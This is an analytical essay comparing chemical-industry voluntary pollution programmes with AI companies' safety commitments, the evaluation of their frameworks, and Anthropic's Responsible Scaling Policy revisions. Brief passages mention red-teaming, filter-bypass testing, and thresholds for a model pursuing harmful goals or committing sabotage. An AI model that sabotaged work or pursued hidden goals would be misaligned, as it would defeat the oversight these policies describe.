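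King and Lenox studied data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They worked out what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

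Firms that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members, as were large firms and firms with well-known names. Members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

It was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time. That test removes lasting differences between companies, but it can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

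Compared with the years before the code, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. This difference did hold under the stricter test. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped mainly by drawing outside attention to the companies that had not joined. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large reductions while falling behind its competitors.

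### Correcting for who joined

Companies choose whether to join, and their reasons may also affect their pollution. If the companies that join are the ones that find pollution hardest to cut, a simple comparison with non-members makes the programme look worse than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias by finding reasons for membership unrelated to the plant they were measuring.

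If regulators put pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey explains the Louisiana plant's membership but should not directly change its emissions. The method fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana, although the researchers' statistical checks gave no sign of this.

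In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, members' plants released about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than non-members' plants with similar characteristics. After the correction, the gap shrank to 3–5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so joining would have offset roughly four years of that decline.

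The same researchers reached quite different estimates for the same industry and period, so the 15.9% should not be taken as precise. But neither version showed that members reduced pollution more than comparable non-members. In the early version, even the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval was only a 2% reduction.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar correction and found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year. Accidents are expensive for the company and hard to hide, which may explain why members worked harder on safety than on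 routine emissions.

### What outside certification added

When The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the trade association replied that it had already replaced its old codes with a modern management system. Certification by outside auditors followed in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. The auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

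Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change, using non-members to account for industry-wide trends. They found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

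The most likely explanation is that auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but do not require it to reach any level of emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, describes these requirements. It also found some relative improvement at certified plants in 2009 and 2010, so certification may work slowly, but those years followed a severe recession.

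### The EPA's request for a 50% cut

In February 1991, the EPA asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, measured against 1988. The list included benzene, mercury, lead and several common solvents. The programme became known as 33/50.

EPA staff wrote to chief executives, starting with the companies that released the most. Nearly 1,300 companies joined. They were only 13% of those eligible but accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. Members could set their own goals or none, and could leave without penalty. In return for joining, they got favourable publicity, certificates and a chance to share information about cleaner methods.

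Releases fell from 1.5 billion pounds (about 680,000 tonnes) in 1988 to half that amount in 1994, a year ahead of schedule, according to EPA (1999). These figures include waste that factories sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. By 1995 the reduction had reached 55%.

The 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure comfortably beat their combined total, but 186 of them missed their individual pledges. Those 186 had together promised to cut 54 million pounds but cut only 14 million, and their releases rose slightly between 1990 and 1995. Other companies more than made up the shortfall by cutting far more than they had promised.

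### How much of the fall did the programme cause?

GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a review by the US Congress's auditors, questioned the programme's success before it ended. About 40% of the reductions reported up to 1992 had happened before the launch, and companies that never joined accounted for about 26%. Releases of chemicals that the EPA had not targeted were falling too.

The EPA's final figures make it possible to separate some of these effects.

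| Group | Fall in releases, 1988–1990 | Fall in releases, 1990–1995 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 17 chemicals, participating companies | 20.5% | 54.6% |
| 17 chemicals, other companies | 7.1% | 35.8% |
| 17 chemicals, all companies | 15.4% | 46.9% |
| Other chemicals in the inventory | 14.3% | 25.3% |

The last two rows are evidence in the programme's favour. Before the launch, releases of the targeted chemicals were falling only slightly faster than releases of the rest, and afterwards they fell nearly twice as much. The gap widened again in 1996, when releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by a further 10.7% and releases of the others barely changed.

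The first two rows are less encouraging. Participants' releases fell by about 10.8% a year before the launch and 14.6% a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 4 percentage points. Other companies' releases fell by 3.6% a year before the launch and 8.5% a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 5 points. Something evidently reduced releases of these 17 chemicals after 1990, but its effect was at least as large at companies that had promised nothing. The baseline covers only two years, so this comparison is only a rough check.

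One cause was the Montreal Protocol, the international treaty to protect the ozone layer. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned their production from 1996. One of them, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, accounted for about 27% of the total fall between 1990 and 1995. The EPA points out that releases of the other 15 chemicals also fell by 50% from their 1988 level, though part of that fall came before the programme's launch. The Clean Air Act was also bringing in strict standards for hazardous air pollutants, including many of the 17.

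Participants' cuts after 1990 came to 406 million pounds, just under half of the total reduction between 1988 and 1995. Their pledges cannot have directly caused more than that, and probably caused much less, because that figure includes reductions that the law would have required anyway.

Economists disagree about how much less. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, used records of which plants took part and found that participants cut releases significantly faster than non-participants. In a preliminary draft, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, they put the participants' annual rate of reduction 35% higher.

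Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined the programme. Only some of the plants had made their own commitment to the EPA. After allowing for other differences, they found no link between a plant's commitment and a fall in its emissions.

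The two studies used different comparison groups. Bi and Khanna included plants whose parent companies had not joined the programme, whereas Vidovic and Khanna compared plants only within participating companies. If a head office joined and then told all its plants to make reductions, the committed and uncommitted plants would improve together, and Vidovic and Khanna would find no difference even though the programme had worked. Bi and Khanna avoid that problem, but the companies they compare may have differed in other ways from the start. Neither result establishes what a company's promise achieved. The programme may well have sped up some reductions, but the evidence does not justify crediting it with the whole 50%.

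### Joining for cover

Responsible Care's record fits two well-known problems with programmes that nobody checks. The first is adverse selection, which arises because a polluting company has more to gain from a good reputation than a clean one does and can get that reputation by joining. The second is moral hazard, which arises because a company that has joined can save money by doing little. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists both among the main obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding, in which companies benefit from others' efforts without contributing.

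King and Lenox describe the result as a "smoke screen". Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. When every member displays the same logo, outsiders find it harder to identify the careless ones. Membership may even protect a company after an accident, because the company can argue that it followed accepted practice.

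There is good evidence that dirtier companies joined Responsible Care, but their motives are less clear, since a company with poor environmental management also has the most to learn from better ones. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing in after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving, both of which one would expect if bad members were steadily driving out good ones. In the early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's paper, most of the raw gap between members and non-members disappeared after they corrected for who joined. That suggests the gap arose more because polluters joined than because membership made companies pollute more, although the larger estimate in the published version is consistent with both.

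### Acting before the law arrives

The prospect of regulation can make a voluntary programme work better. A company that expects a strict law may prefer to cut pollution in its own way first, hoping to soften or avoid the law. According to Vidovic and Khanna's survey of earlier research, plants were more likely to join 33/50 if inspectors visited them often or had penalised them under the Clean Air Act.

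The best example comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. The institute has twice given its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry and less competition between them, so the regulator may not be the only reason the institute succeeded.

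A firm deadline can also produce quick promises. The EPA asked chemical makers to volunteer basic safety data on widely used chemicals, and said it would require tests of any that nobody had sponsored by 1 December 1999. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* reported that more than 190 companies had made commitments covering over 1,100 chemicals well before the deadline.

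Fear of regulation also makes voluntary programmes harder to evaluate. A future law would bind every company, so non-members have the same reason as members to cut emissions early. If both groups do so, comparing them shows no effect, even where the threat of regulation has worked. This could explain part of the fall in emissions among companies that never joined 33/50.

### When voluntary programmes work

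Reviews of voluntary environmental programmes differ on their average effect. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites five studies that found such programmes effective, four that found no benefit, and two, both on Responsible Care, that found members did worse. Several of these studies analyse the same 33/50 data, so they are not independent tests, and almost all of the evidence is from the 1990s. A reasonable reading is that the typical programme achieves a small reduction or none beyond what would have happened anyway. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, use 33/50 to show how hard it is to judge a programme even when it meets its numerical goals.

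Researchers agree more about the conditions for success. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that effective programmes judge compliance impartially (often through third parties), have a forum for changing their rules, and rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. The RSPB researchers' scores support the point about regulation, since schemes backed by regulation or financial incentives scored much better.

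A public register of emissions is probably the most basic requirement, because without one nobody can tell whether the other conditions are working. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care had weak results only because the law required non-members to report too, and they doubted that anyone could repeat their study in most other industries. But the register did not make members improve faster. Somebody still had to turn thousands of plant reports into a fair comparison, and King and Lenox published theirs more than ten years after the code began.

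The evidence on outside audits is mixed. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also relies on auditors who check a company's management system, not its emissions. The two most systematic studies surveyed in the 2013 draft found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001 but got no measurable improvement. Auditing actual emissions would test a promise to reduce them more directly.

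Of the conditions, expulsion has the least evidence, because neither chemical programme used it. King and Lenox argue that a trade association is badly placed to punish its own members, and that sanctions should come from outsiders who know enough to judge each company's performance. Expulsion could hurt a polluter that joined to hide its poor record, since customers and regulators would learn that it had failed. But the association would have to make the expulsion public and admit that it had let the company in.

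## AI companies' promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

When the White House asked AI companies for safety promises in 2023, it had nothing comparable to the public register the EPA could use to measure its 33/50 programme. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments that July. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism for monitoring what the companies did next.

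In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul pledge, made by a group that included some of the same companies. It was easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework.

### Eight promises on three pages

The White House set out the commitments in a three-page document. Two were about product safety and required companies to have people try to make a model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about dangers with governments and each other. Two were about security and required companies to protect their unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could use them to run the model.

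The other four were meant to earn public trust. Companies would mark AI-made sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, research harms to society, and use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version of the pledge applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. It therefore did not cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best, which made the pledge relevant to developers that might never build the industry's most powerful models.

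Much of the wording was vague. Companies would "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing privacy and protecting children. Meta had worked with two child-protection organisations, but critics could object that the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The researchers gave Meta the point because they credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere.

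### What the researchers found

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the 30 yes-or-no items they had drawn from the commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

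The averages for the eight commitments varied even more widely.

| Commitment | Yes-or-no items | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
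| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

The 92% average is inflated because companies whose models produce no sound or images got full marks by default. The eight companies whose models do produce sound or images averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

The commitment to protect model weights is meant to stop criminals or hostile governments from stealing a dangerous model. The average score of 17% for this commitment comes from eight points out of a possible 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other 11 companies earned none. One of those 11 was Palantir, which sells data software and, as far as the researchers knew, builds no frontier models. Elsewhere in the same study, they gave Palantir all three points by default for that reason, which raises the average to 23%. Either way, it is the lowest score in the table.

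The scoring of the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses looks too harsh. The companies promised to set up bounties or prizes, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Doing either would keep the promise, but the researchers scored each option separately, so a company that did only one got 50%. If either option had earned full marks, eight of the 16 companies would have scored 100%, raising the average from 34% to 50%.

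No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable groups, but the researchers gave OpenAI no credit for its part because the fund's description mentioned what AI can do but not its limits or its effects on society. Every company had reported its model's capabilities, though the researchers observe that companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway.

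### How one point comes about

One of the three items on model weights concerns who inside the company can access them. The White House text promised "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Under the researchers' test, a company passed if its public documents showed that it restricted access to the weights to staff who needed them. Restrictions on data or code did not count.

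For evidence, the researchers read each company's main policies and technical reports, then asked an AI search tool a standard question about what the company had done on each item since the beginning of 2023. Two researchers independently scored each company and supported each score with a quotation, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

OpenAI scored 1 because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who may use sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic scored 0 because it discussed tools for managing access in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but did not specifically say that these tools restricted access to the weights.

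Each of the 30 items is worth one point, or 3.3 percentage points. Anthropic scored 24 and OpenAI 25, so one more sentence in Anthropic's policy would have tied them for first. It would be surprising if Anthropic let any employee copy its most valuable asset. Its policy also describes a programme for detecting insider threats, which earned it a point that OpenAI did not get.

Other items were harder to judge. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%) before discussing their differences, while random guessing would produce agreement about half the time. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means very little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for scoring disagreements to explain.

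### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required a company to publish anything about its conduct. A company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them if it published nothing. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, since a detailed description could help someone steal them.

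That excuse is only partly convincing. For each of the three items on weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, apparently without endangering itself, so the 11 companies that scored zero could probably have said more.

A score of 1 needs similar caution, because it means only that a company's own document described the practice. The researchers did not test whether AccessManager works. They also sometimes gave credit for fairly small efforts, as when Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for outside red-teaming for taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

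The researchers sometimes rejected a company's claim to have kept a promise. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers did not count this as information sharing, because they were looking for warnings passed privately to other companies or to governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, after they agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

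### Did the pledge change anything?

The study cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, and the researchers do not claim that it does. All 16 companies had signed, so there were no non-signers to compare them with, whereas Responsible Care could be studied by comparing members with non-members. The companies also had no scores from before July 2023. The search covered everything since the start of that year, so a company could earn points for things it had done before it promised anything. For example, OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, three months before it promised the White House that it would have one.

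Much of the gap in scores seems to reflect what companies were doing before they signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices already fitted the promises better. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety. Unlike in Responsible Care, where heavier polluters were more likely to join, the AI companies already doing the most seem to have signed first, which would make a pledge look more effective than it was.

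The researchers suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, so that the pledge leaves better evidence. The report would say what the company did for each promise and whether it would have done the same without the pledge. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and matches them to its actions, so readers can at least see what the company thinks it has done.

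### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and nine of them had already signed the White House pledge. The newcomers included Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China (now called Z.ai), Samsung and Elon Musk's xAI. The Seoul text, as AGORA archived it, repeats most of the White House promises in one paragraph of "current best practices" and then adds more demanding commitments.

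The deadline for the safety frameworks was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy" any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

This was a clear improvement on the White House wording because it set a deadline and required that somebody be able to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. But each company would choose its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate". It could withhold commercially sensitive details, and it could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

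Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models. He added that formal regulation would eventually have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise confirmed what they had already done. The South Korean company Naver published its framework later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline approached. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, but it took six.

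Four more companies signed after Seoul, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that have published safety frameworks. METR is a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. It introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, so it has some stake in their success. The list as of December 2025 is below, with the four later signatories in italics.

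| What they had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI, *Magic*, *Nvidia* |
| Something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework (6) | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, *01.AI*, *MiniMax* |

IBM had summarised its existing rules for managing AI but had not addressed severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. If neither counts, 12 of the 20 signatories had done what they promised by ten months after the deadline.

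In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 companies against every part of the promise and concluded that most had fallen short. It named Mistral, which had published nothing, but also Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks. This result is worse than METR's count but compatible with it, because METR recorded whether a framework existed, while The Midas Project also checked whether it contained what the companies had promised.

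The most recent check, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers only some of the signatories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published it in July after examining nine leading companies on evidence up to 3 June. Seven of the nine had signed in Seoul. Two of those seven, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no published framework two years after promising one and 16 months after the deadline. The two companies that had not signed, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had not published one either.

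Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories have to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Regulators may therefore have a framework that the public has not seen, but Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one.

### A model that came out before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety test results. Google had told the White House that it would publish such reports, including its safety evaluations. In Seoul it had promised to be open about how it assessed risk and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved.

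Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. A short card appeared about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

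The Seoul text does not settle the argument, because it sets no date for publishing test results and does not mention experimental releases. Google published a report, so on the most charitable reading it kept its word. But the public had been using the model for three weeks before anyone outside the company could read the results, and a safety report is most useful before people start using a product. Google would have had nothing to dispute if the text had required the report to come out no later than the day the public got access.

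### How many frameworks include a halt

Not every published framework contains the strongest promise made in Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 published frameworks clause by clause. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for release, Magic and Nvidia had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

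That leaves six of the 20 companies, rather than 12, whose frameworks covered both, as the Seoul text requires: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July 2026, four of the six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, which did not grade G42 or Microsoft.

A commitment to halt depends on the threshold that triggers it, and the thresholds are mostly described in words. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give someone with basic technical training "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing the model. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development.

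This is a sensible description of the danger, and OpenAI can test for it by comparing how well people perform a task with and without the model. But OpenAI has to decide how much help is meaningful and how much reduction is sufficient. Few AI thresholds can show a failure as clearly as the limit for nonylphenol, which a dye-house either meets or exceeds regardless of what its manager thinks.

### Grading the frameworks

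*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, while frontier AI is a few years old. So the researchers also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion from its competitors. That is nearly three times the median, which means companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

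Governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, had the most room for improvement. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that borrowed the best practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the 12 frameworks gave internal auditors no role, and only Anthropic described a position similar to that of an executive in charge of risk. Banks ordinarily have both, so it is hard to blame their absence on the novelty of AI.

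The median score for analysing risk was 17%, and the best possible score was only 28%. No company scored above 25% on stating how likely and how severe a harm it would accept. The companies had little to copy from one another in these areas, and part of the problem may be that nobody yet knows how to credibly estimate the chance that a model helps cause a catastrophe.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies hedged serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach but requires them to explain why in public, so weakening a commitment without explanation would break one of the few Seoul promises that an outsider can readily check.

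These scores measure whether companies had put a commitment in writing, not how good the commitment was. A company that ignored its excellent framework would score higher than a careful company whose framework was badly written.

The Future of Life Institute tried to take a broader view in its July 2026 index. It gave its evidence to a panel of seven experts, who graded companies in the areas they knew best and could decide for themselves which points mattered most. For safety frameworks, the average grades were:

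- Anthropic: B-
- OpenAI: C+
- Google DeepMind: C
- Meta: C-
- xAI: D
- Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud: D-
- DeepSeek and Mistral: F

The panel used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the panel's grades are not a fully independent confirmation of the earlier scores. The institute also could not verify most of what companies said about themselves. Anthropic, for instance, reported that most of the measures in its framework were fully in operation. The institute recorded the same status for Meta and listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs.

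Signing the Seoul commitments made little difference at the bottom of the list. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed and has no framework, did better than Mistral, which signed. xAI published a framework but ranked only one step above Alibaba. The reviewers thought xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

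Companies with better grades received milder versions of the same criticism. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear whether any internal body could stop a release without the agreement of top executives. Meta's framework gave its board no power over release decisions. Even where a company has plainly committed to holding back a dangerous model, the people who would have to enforce that commitment generally answer to the people who want to release the model.

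## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. Scaling means training larger and more capable models, which is Anthropic's main business. The company withdrew the promise in February 2026. By then the policy had changed what Anthropic built, but it had never forced a pause.

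### How the promise worked

The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to give serious help in making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not easily specify safeguards for models several generations away.

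If tests showed that a new model could help make such a weapon, and the filters meant to block requests for such help were not ready, Anthropic would have to delay the release and stop training more capable models until they were. That prospect was supposed to make managers build the filters early. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act.

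The promise had a narrow exception from the start. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The company gave the example of a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI might help prevent.

### Looser rules before the first test

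After a year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and found a few lapses. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic disclosed these lapses and judged that they had posed minimal risk.

In Version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic relaxed several of the rules it had broken. It extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and it dropped the fixed safety margin because nobody could predict it reliably. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. These were sensible responses to what it had learned, but an outsider can check a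 fixed test and a date more easily than an argument.

The same version widened the exception. Anthropic "might lower" its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records two more revisions in 2025. Version 2.1, in March, added a threshold for models that could help government weapons programmes and split the threshold for automating AI research into two. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. Two months later Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safety level for the first time. It had named some dangers beyond that level but no longer had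 to define the tests for them in advance.

Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month the standard took effect. Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that people seeking weapons were more likely to get around the filters than to steal a model.

### What the policy achieved

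The threat of delay seems to have worked at ASL-3. To meet that standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous chemical and biological content, and it has kept improving them. It says the cost was reasonable. This is the company's own account, and it might have built the classifiers anyway, but a requirement with a deadline makes such work harder to postpone.

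The effect on rivals is easier to confirm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, and METR found that all three early policies set conditions for halting both development and release. According to Williams and Freund, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union also drew on such frameworks.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. It deleted language from earlier versions that described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections as an unconditional promise but moved stronger ones, such as security against theft by governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

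Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals did less. Now it begins with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Version 2.2 required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals if that model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only the next higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

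Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the threshold did not apply. But it had relied on judgement to decide whether a model reached the old threshold, and it changed the threshold before that judgement could put the company at a disadvantage.

### What replaced it

The new policy depends more on disclosure. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, safeguards and other safety work. These goals are not "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress.

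By April 2026 Anthropic had completed a goal that only required it to launch research projects on security, and had replaced it with more detailed goals. In October it completed a harder one, nearly three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological-weapons filters. The goal was for the system to match or beat what outsiders had found in Anthropic's bug bounties, and Anthropic made that comparison itself.

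Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. The report must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the explanation relies heavily on competitors being dangerous too, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must approve it.

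These reports can be candid, and few companies publish anything comparable about their main product. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe harmful tendencies that the company had missed. It also argued that if such tendencies existed and were pervasive, the company's precautions were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

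Outside experts have to review a report only if it both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of progress into one, and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. None of Anthropic's models met that definition of "highly capable" when the policy came out.

Anthropic amended the policy three times in the next three months:

- Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified how to measure the speeding-up of AI progress and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.
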